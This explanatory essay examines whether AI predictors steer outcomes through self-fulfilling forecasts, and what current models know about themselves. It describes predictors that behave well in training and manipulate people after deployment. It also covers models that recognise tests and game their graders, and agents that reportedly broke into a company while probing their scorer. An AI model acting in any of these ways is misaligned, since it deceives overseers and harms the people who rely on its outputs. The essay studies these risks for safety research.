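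Hubinger and colleagues give a small example from GPT-3.5, a 2022 language model. It wrote an article about the future of AI and, when they asked who the author was, answered "an AI writer". Its training to follow instructions may have biased it towards that answer.

The danger grows as the request gets harder. Suppose the predictor assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a deceptive superintelligence that already exists and would certainly produce the requested breakthrough. If humans have a 5% chance of producing the breakthrough themselves, the AI produced it in about 2% of the cases where it appears. If humans have a 1 in 10,000 chance, that share rises to about 91%.

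### Asking about a world without oracles

Byrnes expected that his oracle would eventually read about itself. After its cancer cure made the news, the least improbable way to cure Alzheimer's disease might be for "those scientists in Mexico" to ask their oracle. He suggested asking instead for a scenario in which the inventors have no access to any AI oracle. Maxwell said that a similar suggestion from a reader "could work."

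Asking about a world without forecasters would deal with most of the routes above if the predictor took the question literally. That world contains no forecast to adjust, no box on the desk and no copy to simulate. For the petrol town, though, the predictor would answer 0.4, which becomes wrong once the operators publish it. The method therefore suits questions whose answer should be the same in that world and in ours, such as whether a drug cures Alzheimer's disease.

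The answer depends a lot on how the operators ask their questions. Byrnes imagined software that searches the world model directly and can rule out every scenario containing an oracle. Hubinger and colleagues assume that people can specify only what the predictor observes, for instance by giving it a news report that all AI research has stopped. If the predictor considers it more probable that a deceptive AI faked the report than that AI research really ended, it will treat an AI as the most likely author of a report that was meant to rule AIs out.

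The proposed remedy is to specify events that would hold back AI without being too improbable, such as the destruction of chip factories or a nuclear war. But no such event can lower the predictor's estimate of AI involvement below the probability it already gives to a hidden superintelligence existing. Training only on data from before powerful AI existed would lower that probability, though the predictor would then learn nothing from later data.

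Rewording the question does not protect against an agent among the predictor's hypotheses. If the predictor relies on that hypothesis, the agent also determines the prediction of what a world without oracles would look like.

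## Does training give a predictor a model of itself?

So far, we have assumed that each predictor either has or lacks a self-model. Engineers can't simply decide whether a neural network has one, because training sets the network's parameters. If a self-model helps reduce training error, one may appear without anyone planning it.

Much of the debate goes back to a short story, Abram Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). A company has a machine that learns to predict anything, and the characters disagree about what it will do. An intern points out that several forecasts might each come true if announced, so the machine will have to choose among them somehow. A mathematician says that training only moves the machine's outputs closer to what happened, which is different from searching for the outputs that score best. On this view, the forecasts might cycle without ever settling.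 An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where traders profit by knowing what others don't. But a trader could also pay 1p for a contract worth £1 if some unlikely event happens, and then cause the event. Demski did not intend any of the characters to be entirely right.

John Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), a reply to this story, describes a predictor that models itself as it would model a volcano. The prize was for the first reader to explain clearly what could go wrong with such a predictor.

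### Self-knowledge has to come from somewhere

Maxwell argues that a learner finds patterns only in the data it receives, and that those data usually don't describe the learner. So the predictor can learn about itself only by observation. Likewise, people aren't born knowing how their brains work.

He compared prediction to file compression, which also depends on finding regularities. A zip program is not unusually good at compressing its own source code, even though that code makes it work. Similarly, a trained network would do terribly at predicting some of its own weights from the others in the same layer, because it was never trained for that task.

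The engineer in Demski's story assumes that the predictor can take its own answer into account while working it out. Maxwell objected that this would require time travel, because the answer doesn't exist until the computation has finished. Demski replied that the predictor might still have a good guess. A person who has eaten at the same restaurant for years can usually predict their own order. The guess becomes less reliable if the predictor uses it to adjust its forecast, because its forecasts may then change too quickly for it to learn to predict them.

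### The argument from simplicity

Evan Hubinger's objection was about the network rather than the data. Machine learning tends to favour simple functions. If the data contain so much information about the predictor that the network has to model how the predictor makes forecasts, then the network holds much of the same information twice, in the machinery that produces its forecasts and in its model of the world. Using the same machinery for both would be simpler, so training should favour it. Maxwell had used the word "ego" for special treatment of the predictor in its own world model, and Hubinger thought this sharing would count as one.

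Maxwell asked why there would be two copies, since the prediction machinery is code and the code isn't in the data. Hubinger answered that training favours a simple *model*, whatever the data contain. In a system like GPT-2, a language model from 2019, programmers supply only the general architecture, and everything specific about how it predicts is in the trained weights.

It is hard to tell how strong this pressure is. Under Solomonoff induction, saving only 20 bits would make the shared version about a million times as probable, but gradient descent has no such exact rule.

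Maxwell accepted that a network might find its own predictions unusually easy to predict, but denied that it would therefore recognise itself. By analogy, someone who sees a stapler may assume that it works like every other stapler without thinking that all staplers are the same object. To conclude that one stapler keeps moving around the office, they must first notice it as an object each time. Maxwell argued that a predictor might never notice its own machinery in this way, but Hubinger still disagreed.

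Maxwell and Hubinger also disagreed about what the human case shows. Maxwell mentioned people who report losing their sense of self through meditation or drugs, which suggested to him that the ego is an evolved adaptation that thinking doesn't require. Hubinger replied that people have poor models of their brains but very good models of *themselves*, and that this is the relevant comparison. He also found it odd to reassure people by comparing a predictor to a neuroscientist, since a neuroscientist is the sort of goal-directed agent they hoped not to build.

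Reusing machinery seems to be different from recognising oneself. Suppose the petrol predictor has to predict what the machine at the town hall will publish next week. If it shares machinery in Hubinger's sense, it can run its own forecasting routine on that machine's data and will probably get the right answer. But it still might not represent that the town hall will publish the answer it is now computing. Even if it did, it would need another reason to compare answers by their effects. Hubinger's argument therefore supports accurate self-prediction better than it supports steering. However, accurate self-prediction is enough for some routes to self-fulfilling answers, such as when a predictor simulates itself.

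The argument also depends on the training data containing enough information about the predictor. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model trained on historical data has never influenced that data, but that a close predecessor may have. Recent web pages could include text by earlier, very similar language models. That might be enough to make it useful for a language model trained on those pages to model such systems. Researchers have since measured how much information language models have about themselves.

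### Whether the forecasts affect the training data

Lukas Finnveden, another reader of Maxwell's essay, saw no reason why training would favour a dualist predictor. If a model happened to model its own behaviour correctly and find fixed points, its forecasts would come true, and training would favour it over models whose forecasts failed. Maxwell replied that this could happen only if the results of those forecasts were in the training data.

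Finnveden then realised that he and Maxwell were imagining different kinds of training. Maxwell meant *offline training*, on data fixed in advance. Finnveden meant *online training*, in which the predictor publishes forecasts and the developers wait for the outcomes, then train it on them. Finnveden agreed that an offline predictor would probably end up dualist. Maxwell thought that the online version sounded more like reinforcement learning, which was not the design he was defending.

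But developers might adopt online training without noticing the difference. If they ask a predictor about next month and compute its error once the month is over, they may think they are doing ordinary supervised learning. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the example of a system that predicts stock prices online. If people trade on a prediction before the price used to score it is known, the system has an incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, such as predicting that a stock will be worth nothing in a week.

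Finnveden's distinction explains much of the disagreement, but offline training doesn't guarantee a predictor that ignores its own influence. Hubinger and colleagues point out that historical data contain no cases in which the model's own prediction changed the outcome, and none in which it should have but didn't. Training on these data therefore rewards neither allowing for influence nor ignoring it, so what the model does once people read its predictions depends on how it generalises.

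In the petrol town, for example, three different predictors would learn to answer 0.4 from the old records, with identical training errors. Once the town starts publishing the answers, one might continue to give the historical frequency, 0.4. Another might look for a forecast that will be correct after publication and give 0.6. The third might minimise its expected error, taking its own influence into account, and give 1.

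Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, describe how offline training might produce the predictor that answers 0.6. It may learn an accurate model of the world and learn to match its predictions to its beliefs, but never learn to choose predictions for the outcomes they bring about, because doing so gives no advantage on old data. If it later models its own influence correctly, it has to predict a fixed point, because only there does the prediction match what it believes will happen once the prediction is made.

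### Online training can reward two different things

The effect of online training depends on how the learner uses the outcomes. Suppose the petrol forecaster publishes 0.5 in half of the weeks and 0.7 in the rest, and shortages follow in 55% of the 0.5 weeks and 65% of the 0.7 weeks. A learner that uses gradient descent compares each forecast with what followed it. The 0.5 weeks push its average forecast up and the 0.7 weeks push it down by the same amount, so the average stays at 0.6.

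A reinforcement learner instead compares the scores of the two forecasts. The average squared error was 0.25 for a forecast of 0.5 and 0.23 for a forecast of 0.7, so the learner shifts towards 0.7 and, if it keeps experimenting, eventually reaches 1. It can do this without modelling why higher forecasts score better.

Treutlein and Hudson explain that policy-gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, include the term that ordinary gradient descent omits. Q-learning can learn to estimate the score of each possible forecast and then choose the one with the highest estimate. It too would arrive at the performatively optimal prediction.

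In a single town, the scores vary so much from week to week that the forecaster would have to publish 0.7 for about 360 weeks before the advantage of 0.02 exceeded two standard errors. A company that forecasts for a thousand similar towns could collect enough data in one week.

Finnveden also proposed a cruder algorithm, which makes a random change at each step, with a size proportional to its error. He was fairly confident that an algorithm that just tries things until something works would end up looking for fixed points. In the petrol town, this depends on how the error is measured. If it is the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency of shortages, the changes shrink to zero as the forecast approaches 0.6, and the algorithm settles there. If it is the average squared error, the changes never stop, because this error is at least 0.2 for every forecast. The changes are smaller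 at high forecasts, so with small steps the algorithm spends about 2.25 times as long near 1 as near 0.

### Testing for hidden incentives

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests whether learning algorithms exploit their influence over their own future data. It calls an incentive *hidden* if exploiting that influence would improve performance but the learner behaves as if it wouldn't. A small change to the training procedure may reveal a hidden incentive.

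In the simplest test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers. Both have an average of zero, so predicting zero for each gives the lowest expected error. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next step. This exaggeration adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now, but removes all uncertainty about the other number on the next step. The more a learner exaggerates, the worse it does on the test.

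Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent passed the test. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, an outer loop that tunes settings such as the learning rate. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%, then makes small random changes to the settings. With this outer loop, learners often failed the test, although the loss function was the same. Failures were more common with large populations and short intervals. In a large population, a few learners are likely to exaggerate by chance and then score unusually well, so the outer loop copies them.

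Krueger and colleagues' other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the present round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point. Always defecting averages −0.5 points a round, and always cooperating averages 0. The researchers trained the agents to maximise only their present reward, so the agents should have learned to defect. With ordinary training, they almost always did. With population-based training that used large populations and short intervals, they often cooperated with their future selves.

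Surprisingly, this happened even when the outer loop compared the agents after every round, using only that round's reward. Suppose five agents are all cooperating and earning 0. One switches to defection and earns 0.5, so the outer loop copies it over one of the others. In the next round, the copy earns 0.5 because the agent it replaced had just cooperated, but the original defector earns −0.5 because it had just defected. In the round after that, both defectors earn −0.5 and the outer loop starts replacing them with cooperators, so defection has trouble spreading.

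An agent can also fail with no outer loop. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning, again counting only the present reward, and 10 out of 30 learned to cooperate most of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be either one, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −0.5. But these agents usually repeated their last move, so they mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earns 0, and defected after defecting, which earns −0.5. This kept the estimated values of the two moves close together, and some agents were still cooperating after 50,000 steps. However, the failures occurred only with a special starting point, including an artificial memory of defecting twice in a row. Otherwise, the agents always learned to defect.

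The learners in these tests were far too simple to have a self-model. The predictor in the first test consisted of two adjustable numbers, and each agent in the population-based version of the dilemma had only one. The training process exploited their influence by keeping the learners that had benefited from it. Any steering was done by the learner and the training process together, as with the thermostat and its designers. Training can therefore produce outputs that exploit their own effects long before the learner is complex enough to represent them.

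### The recommender experiment

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of users and ten types of articles. A small neural network predicted which article each user would click, and its prediction determined which article appeared at the top. Users who liked the top article became more likely to return, and seeing it always increased their interest in its topic. Users would therefore change under any recommender, and the experiment tested whether population-based training made them change more.

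In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training. It also changed the mix of users faster, and changed users' interests faster and by more. The site typically ended up with only one type of user after a few hundred steps. Greater accuracy did not fully explain the extra change. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders from population-based training changed their users more than equally accurate ones from ordinary training, but below 60% they changed them less. Krueger and colleagues suggest that only recommenders that perform fairly well can exploit the incentive to change users.

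The simulation is weaker evidence than the simple tests. The pattern held only if the site started with a roughly even mix of users and that mix could change faster than individual users' interests. Krueger and colleagues call the simulation an extremely crude representation of reality, so it can't show how much a real recommender would change its users.

Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner benefits from its influence. This reduced failures in both simple tests to nearly the level of ordinary training, although in small populations with very short intervals, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time. It also prevented the failures in Q-learning. In the news simulation, it had little effect on how much the users changed, and it made ordinary training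 less effective. The researchers think the method doesn't suit that simulation, because the copies of the site become increasingly different and a recommender that works well in one may work badly in another.

Later theoretical work supports their explanation. Treutlein and Hudson argue that if developers search for a learning algorithm with low total loss over an episode, the search will favour algorithms that optimise their own influence, even if the developers never intended to reward this. Hudson lists economic competition as another source of this pressure. Suppose two companies sell petrol forecasts, each to its own set of similar towns. One publishes 0.6, while the other publishes 1 and has a lower average squared error. Towns that compare these records will switch to the second company and then run short of petrol more often.

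These are theoretical arguments, not replications. The 2020 experiments show that an outer loop can reveal a hidden incentive in very small learners, but not how often this happens when developers train large models.

### Would a predictor sacrifice accuracy now for easier questions later?

The learners that failed the first test made a worse prediction now in return for an easier one later. Some people worry that a capable predictor would do this deliberately, even after purely offline training. The essay *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* argues that hard prediction problems favour general abilities. A general predictor makes thousands of small decisions every second about what to attend to and which computations to run, and training shapes all of them to make its predictions accurate. If the predictor later became able to influence people or break into its own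 hardware, it would naturally generalise by using those abilities for the same purpose. It wouldn't have to practise, because it could work out how to affect the world from what it already knew.

One reader replied that training would remove any such tendency as it appeared. If part of the network shifts a forecast away from the network's best estimate to make later questions easier, the present forecast gets worse, so the gradient weakens that part. Reinforcement learning might offset this by rewarding the later gains, but offline training doesn't reward them. In the petrol town, a forecast of 1 has an expected squared error of 0.60 on the old records, compared with 0.24 for a forecast of 0.4.

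The essay's author answered that there might be no error for training to remove, because a predictor that understood its situation could forecast normally throughout training and manipulate people only after deployment. The reader agreed that such a predictor would do well in training, but replied that so would one that forecast normally in training and afterwards crashed or displayed a picture of a paperclip. A good training score therefore doesn't explain why training would produce the manipulative one.

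The reader also pointed out that gradient descent would have to reach it through less competent versions, which would sometimes mistake training for deployment. If a predictor made this mistake once in a thousand questions and answered 1 instead of 0.4, its average error would rise by 0.00036. That increase is tiny, but it always pushes training in the same direction. The same pressure could teach a network to hide its plans better, though the reader thought the network could much more easily learn not to plan this way at all.

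This reply is fairly convincing if the tendency develops gradually. It is weaker if the predictor learns how to influence people only once it can also tell when it is in training, because less competent versions would then never make the mistakes that reveal the tendency.

The reply also doesn't apply to influence that doesn't reduce accuracy. The founder's startup had correct forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, both with an expected squared error of 0.09. In online training, a predictor that always chose 0.9 to gain some later advantage would make no extra immediate error, so the gradient would have nothing to correct. The reply is also about gradient descent, whereas the outer loop in the experiments preserved learners that were still making an immediate error.

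The reader then argued that training rewards a predictor for getting close to the lowest error any predictor could have achieved on the same data. Making the world easier to predict lowers both the predictor's error and this minimum, so it brings no advantage. The author objected that a predictor could also close the gap by making the world so random that no other predictor could do better. The reader doubted that training would lead to this, because while any pattern remained, gradient descent would improve the prediction of that pattern without rewarding the predictor for destroying it.

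### What each kind of training rewards

Developers often save several versions of a model during training, called checkpoints, and deploy the one that scores best. This selection rewards influence only if each checkpoint's score depends on events that its own forecasts affected. Suppose one checkpoint forecasts 0.6 and a second forecasts 1. If each publishes its forecast in its own town, the second has the lower error, 0.20 against 0.24. But if the developers score both on records from a town where 0.6 was the published forecast, the second has the higher error, 0.40 against 0.24.

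A single model may go through several kinds of training, such as offline training on text followed by reinforcement learning. The table shows what each kind rewards and which forecast it would favour in the petrol town. A model rewarded for exploiting its influence will not necessarily learn to do so.

| Training regime | How it judges a forecast | What it rewards | Forecast in the petrol town |
|---|---|---|---|
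| Offline | Against records that existed before training | Accuracy on those records, with no reward for using influence or for ignoring it | 0.4 in training; possibly 0.4, 0.6 or 1 once people read the forecasts |
| Online supervised, by gradient descent | Against the outcomes that followed it, which each update treats as given | Forecasts that are correct once published | 0.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on real outcomes | By the score it earned, including its effect on the outcome | Forecasts that make the event easier to predict, and also easier later questions if later scores count | 1 |
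| Selection among checkpoints, each scored on outcomes it affected | By the average score of the checkpoint that made it | Useful influence, even if it arose by chance | The highest forecast that any checkpoint makes |
| Selection among checkpoints, all scored on the same old records | Against records that no checkpoint affected | Accuracy on those records | The forecast closest to 0.4 |

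## What do today's models know about themselves and their effects?

The simplest learners that exploited their own influence had only one or two adjustable numbers, too few to represent themselves. Large language models have billions and are trained on a lot of text about language models, so they might well have learned some kind of self-model. Researchers can test for parts of one.

A model may know facts about itself, such as which company made it, and may be able to predict its own answers. It may also recognise whether it is in training, taking a test or serving the public, and it may choose an answer because of what the answer will cause. A model can have some of these abilities without the others. For example, one that forecasts petrol shortages could know that OpenAI made it, that it is about to answer 0.4 and that the town hall will publish the answer, yet not consider the effects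 of that answer when choosing it.

### Facts about itself

GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, can answer correctly when asked what it is. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Looking Inward*, don't count this as introspection, because the model probably got the fact from its training data or its prompt.

Models can also describe habits that no text has described to them, which is more surprising. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) finetuned models (trained them further) on decisions that followed randomly generated weights for each option's attributes. A model might learn to choose flats as if ceiling height mattered three times as much as rent. The training examples contained only decisions, but the models could afterwards report how heavily they weighed each attribute. Training them to give such reports made the reports more accurate.

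Models can also describe changes in their general character. Finetuning on a narrow set of harmful examples sometimes makes a model harmful in many other situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. According to *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), such models describe themselves as more harmful without seeing any examples in the prompt, and the descriptions shift back when further training corrects the behaviour. To show that these descriptions are about the model itself, one would have to check that its description of AI systems in general doesn't shift just as much. A model behaving strategically might also lie about itself.

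In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of self-description with a rank-1 adapter, which is about the smallest addition to a network's weights that the usual method allows. Adding a single fixed vector to the network's internal activity reproduced nearly all of the adapter's effect on behaviour. Different tasks had separate representations, which looks more like a collection of unconnected facts than a self-model that a predictor could use to reason about its forecasts.

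The ability is also unreliable in models without special training, according to *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which proposes training an add-on that makes models report what finetuning has taught them.

### Predicting its own answers

A predictor that accounts for the effect of its forecast needs some idea of what the forecast will be. Binder and colleagues tested a simple form of self-prediction. They showed a model a prompt, such as a request to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji", and asked what the second character of its response would be. They then gave the model the prompt alone. If it answered "Togo", the correct prediction was "o". They asked about properties of the response because a model could "predict" the response itself just by answering the prompt.

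The models had to predict their own behaviour without writing out any reasoning. Before finetuning, they were about as accurate as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then finetuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on six datasets that were not in the training data. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6% to 49.4%, and the accuracy of Meta's Llama 70B rose from 26.4% to 48.5%.

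Another model could also learn Llama's habits from those examples, so the researchers finetuned GPT-4o on the same number and kind of examples of Llama's behaviour. GPT-4o predicted Llama with only 31.8% accuracy, although it was the more capable model. Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6% accuracy, well below GPT-4o's 49.4% for itself. More data didn't close the gap, since in a separate test GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples.

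Binder and colleagues also changed a model's behaviour after it had learned to predict itself. They finetuned GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed GPT-4o's answers to other prompts. They did not train it to predict its new behaviour, but where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

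They suggest that the model runs its usual computation for the prompt, then works out the property of the result. This is roughly what one would expect from Evan Hubinger's argument that a network would reuse its own machinery to predict itself. The evidence is weaker for his claim that ordinary training would favour such reuse. An appendix to the preprint *Looking Inward* (2024) reports that, before special training, only GPT-4o did better than always guessing the most common answer, and only barely.

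The effect also disappears on harder tasks. Models couldn't predict the name of the main character in a story they would write, or tell whether their own answers were biased towards an opinion. Training models to predict themselves didn't consistently improve their results on broader tests of self-knowledge, or on tasks where copies of a model have to coordinate. These failures matter more for an oracle that writes long answers than for a predictor that outputs one number.

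To find a fixed point, a predictor may also need to know how its answer would change if its input changed. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) asked models how the details of a case, such as the size of a house, would have to differ for them to answer differently. Models could find changes that worked. But when the researchers told them to find the smallest one by predicting their own answers, those predictions were often wrong. The paper presents this as an anecdotal observation.

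### Does a model describe itself or AI in general?

*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behavior better, on average, than other models predicted it (p = 0.021). The four tasks included predicting the tenth word of their own response and which side of an ethical dilemma they would take after reasoning about it at length.

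They also finetuned a small model to begin its responses to certain prompts with particular words. It then correctly answered questions about what its first word would be, though it had never seen such questions. But it could have done this without predicting its own behavior, because a model that ignored the question and responded to the prompt would produce the same word. The small model's success in predicting its second word is harder to explain this way. Binder and colleagues designed their questions to rule out this explanation.

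Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models about their habits instead of single answers and found almost no self-knowledge. They measured how often each of twelve models behaved in a certain way under different conditions, such as how often it gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when the user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates. The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was 0.04 when the model saw only a description of the situation, and 0.24 when it saw the exact test questions.

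But when the same question was about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. Other models' answers about *themselves* predicted the target model even better, with a correlation of 0.35. So the models seem to answer questions about "you" from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, perhaps learned from text about them. Asking about "you" did make the answers more flattering. Where a high rate was harmful, models estimated their own rate about 15 percentage points lower than that of AI agents in general.

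Blandfort and Pawar suggest how both sets of results could be right. The network has to compute its answer to a single prompt, so finetuning can connect a self-report to that computation. But no single computation represents how often the network gives in across thousands of conversations. If so, a predictor could predict one of its own forecasts more easily than its long-term tendencies. Predicting one forecast is enough to look for a fixed point, but a plan that depended on the predictor's answers to many later questions would require predicting those tendencies too.

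Training a model to describe its habits can also change those habits. Blandfort and Pawar finetuned four models on records of the models' own behaviour, but the finetuning changed that behaviour, so the models partly described how they had behaved before. The forecaster in the petrol town had the same problem when it published last year's rate of shortages. Repeating the procedure might eventually produce an accurate description if each round changed the behaviour less than the one before.

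### Noticing its own internal activity

When a model says it has noticed something about its own thinking, it may be imitating people who say such things. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) tried to avoid this problem by changing the model's internal activity and checking whether its reports changed too. Lindsey recorded the activity that a word such as "dust" produced in a Claude model, subtracted the average activity for other words, and used the difference as a representation of dust. Lindsey then added this representation to the model's activity while asking whether the model detected an "injected thought".

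At the best injection strength and location, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept on about 20% of trials. A trial counted only if the model reported the injection before mentioning the word, so it couldn't have worked out the answer from its own text. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. It did much worse when it was asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, with no explanation of the experiment. In that case, 2 of 50 responses suggested that it had noticed the injection.

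Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to the kind of self-model that matters for a predictor, one that represents the system as the source of its outputs. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's response and then asked about it. The model said the word was an accident. When Lindsey also added the representation of bread to the model's activity beforehand, the model said it had meant to write the word. Its judgement about whether an output was its own therefore depended on its earlier internal activity. However, the model was judging an existing output rather than comparing answers it might give.

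Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such models monitor their internal states at all. In Lindsey's main experiment, "someone changed my activity" and "my activity is unusual" are true on the same trials. So they added a condition in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without anyone changing its activity. Four open-weight models (models that anyone can download and modify) still often reported that someone had changed their activity, even when instructed to tell the two apart. Singh and colleagues couldn't run the test on Lindsey's models, which only Anthropic can modify in this way.

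They also re-examined experiments in which models learn to predict labels computed from their own activity. Simple classifiers that saw only the input text did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

Evidence from inside the network is consistent with an alarm for unusual activity. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examined Gemma3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, and found that some of its features produce the answer "no" by default. Other features respond to many kinds of injected vectors and suppress that default. The network can therefore detect a change inside itself, but this doesn't require a model of how the network is organized.

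Models may be able to detect more than they normally report. When researchers removed the part of Gemma3-27B's activity that drives refusals, the share of injections it detected rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Prompts also affect accuracy. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), a document about introspection lowered Llama-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% but raised a Qwen model's. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the evidence that models have privileged access to their own states as mixed. It cites one clearly negative result, in which models' stated judgements about their linguistic knowledge matched their own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

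### Recognising a test

A predictor that forecasts normally in training and manipulates people afterwards must be able to tell whether it is still in training. The closest ability that researchers measure is evaluation awareness, the ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, looked for it in six open-weight models. They compared each model's internal activity when it was told it was talking to a real user with its activity when it was told it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then tested whether the difference also separated real users' messages from questions in an honesty benchmark. At each model's best layer, it did so with an AUC above 0.7 (chance is 0.5).

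In every model, at least 93.9% of responses to the benchmark showed no sign of evaluation awareness. How test-like a prompt scored on the internal measure was only weakly correlated with whether the model talked about being tested, with a correlation of at most 0.19. But when Heidari and colleagues pushed the models' internal activity towards the "evaluator" side, the models talked about being tested more often. Reading a model's responses is therefore a poor way to find out whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use.

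Benchmark questions also differ from users' messages in style, so the internal measure may partly reflect how much a text looks like an exam question. Recognising an exam question is much easier than knowing that one's answer will be scored. Even so, evaluation awareness already causes practical problems. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a frontier model was misaligned, because the model talked so often about being tested that the results were unreliable.

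### Do larger models and later training stages show more?

Developers pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then finetune it on example responses, and often train it further on people's preferences and with reinforcement learning. Models that have only been pretrained generally show less self-knowledge, though not in every test.

None of the pretrained models that Lindsey tested did better than chance at detecting injections. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested versions of OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers publish one from each stage of training. Before preference training, the model claimed to detect injections more often when there were none than when there were some. After preference training on pairs of responses, one labeled better than the other, its detection rate was about 10 percentage points higher than its false alarm rate. Training on only the better responses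 did not have this effect, nor did training on pairs with shuffled labels.

A pretrained model also has little practice at answering questions, so it may fail only because it doesn't do what the experimenter asks. Heidari and colleagues avoided this problem by measuring internal activity, and found that pretrained OLMo models already separated tests from ordinary use. The separation improved after finetuning on example responses and then stayed about the same. The share of responses showing some evaluation awareness rose from 0.9% in the pretrained 32-billion-parameter model to 6.1% in the final reasoning version. The smaller OLMo model had no such steady rise after finetuning.

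Reinforcement learning seems to make models talk about tests more. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness in a model's reasoning rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) compares checkpoints from the line of models that includes OpenAI's o3. Late checkpoints did more "metagaming" (reasoning about the test and its grader) than early ones. GPT-5.5, a newer model, did not metagame more than the late checkpoints.

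The effect of size depends on the ability. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests, and that the improvement followed a power law. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026), Qwen models showed evaluation awareness in their behaviour only at 30 billion parameters and above. That conclusion depends somewhat on the measure. Judged by response length alone, the 30-billion-parameter model showed a difference but the 235-billion-parameter model didn't.

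Size also helps models report preferences they have learned. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), researchers trained Qwen models to choose on behalf of 100 characters with random preferences. Even without this training, all but the smallest model described their choices better than chance, probably because common sense guided both the choices and the descriptions. Only the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, showed signs of reporting the random preferences, which common sense can't reveal. During its training, performance at choosing improved only modestly, to 0.92, while the accuracy of its self-reports jumped to 0.83. Nobody had trained it to give reports, so in this case some self-knowledge emerged as a by-product of learning a behaviour.

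Introspection is less clearly linked to capability. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were the most capable models in Lindsey's experiments and detected the most injections, but capability made little difference among the other models. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Naphade and colleagues also found no clear ranking by capability. Blandfort and Pawar tested more recent models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, and found that these models described their own habits no better than small models did. The estimated improvement in the correlation was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.12 to 0.17, so a small benefit is still possible.

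### Choosing answers for their effects

This evidence shows that some models have part of what they would need to choose answers because of their effects, often in a weak or unreliable form. It does not show that any model chooses answers this way.

There is some evidence that models act on what they conclude about a test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* counted how often a model recognised a prompt as a test of its preferences and then gave an answer that the stated grader would mark down. This was rare in the o3 line and much more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the information about the grader was in the user's message. The count doesn't show that recognising the test caused the answer. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their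 scorer worked.

Agents of that kind have tools and receive tasks that require them to change things, so one would expect them to consider the effects of their actions. A forecaster can affect the world only through its forecast. A search of the literature up to October 2026 found no experiment in which researchers told a language-model forecaster that people would read and act on its forecast, then measured whether the forecast changed.

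The closest study to this question is *Reflexivity as Prompt* (2026), which told models that financial markets reinforce their own movements and asked them to predict whether prices would rise or fall. The information helped Gemini in most conditions, helped GPT-5 only when it also saw a longer price history, and helped Claude little. But investors drove those movements, and the study did not tell the models that their own forecasts would affect the market.

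### An experiment on forecasters

The missing experiment could be run simply with the petrol town example. Researchers would tell a model the town's old shortage rate and its reaction function, 0.3 + 0.5*p*. In one version of the prompt, the model's forecast stays sealed until the week is over, so the correct answer is 0.4. In the other, the town hall publishes the forecast, so the correct answer is 0.6.

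Another version keeps the model's forecast sealed but says that the town hall will publish a rival's forecast of 0.4. The correct answer is then 0.5. If a model answers 0.5 here but still answers 0.4 when its own forecast will be published, it can work out how drivers react to a forecast but doesn't apply this to its own forecast.

A published forecast of 0.6 wouldn't show whether the model was steering. To find out, the researchers could change the town so that a shortage is 10 percentage points less likely with any forecast or none. The reaction function would then be 0.2 + 0.5*p*, and each way of choosing the forecast would give a different answer.

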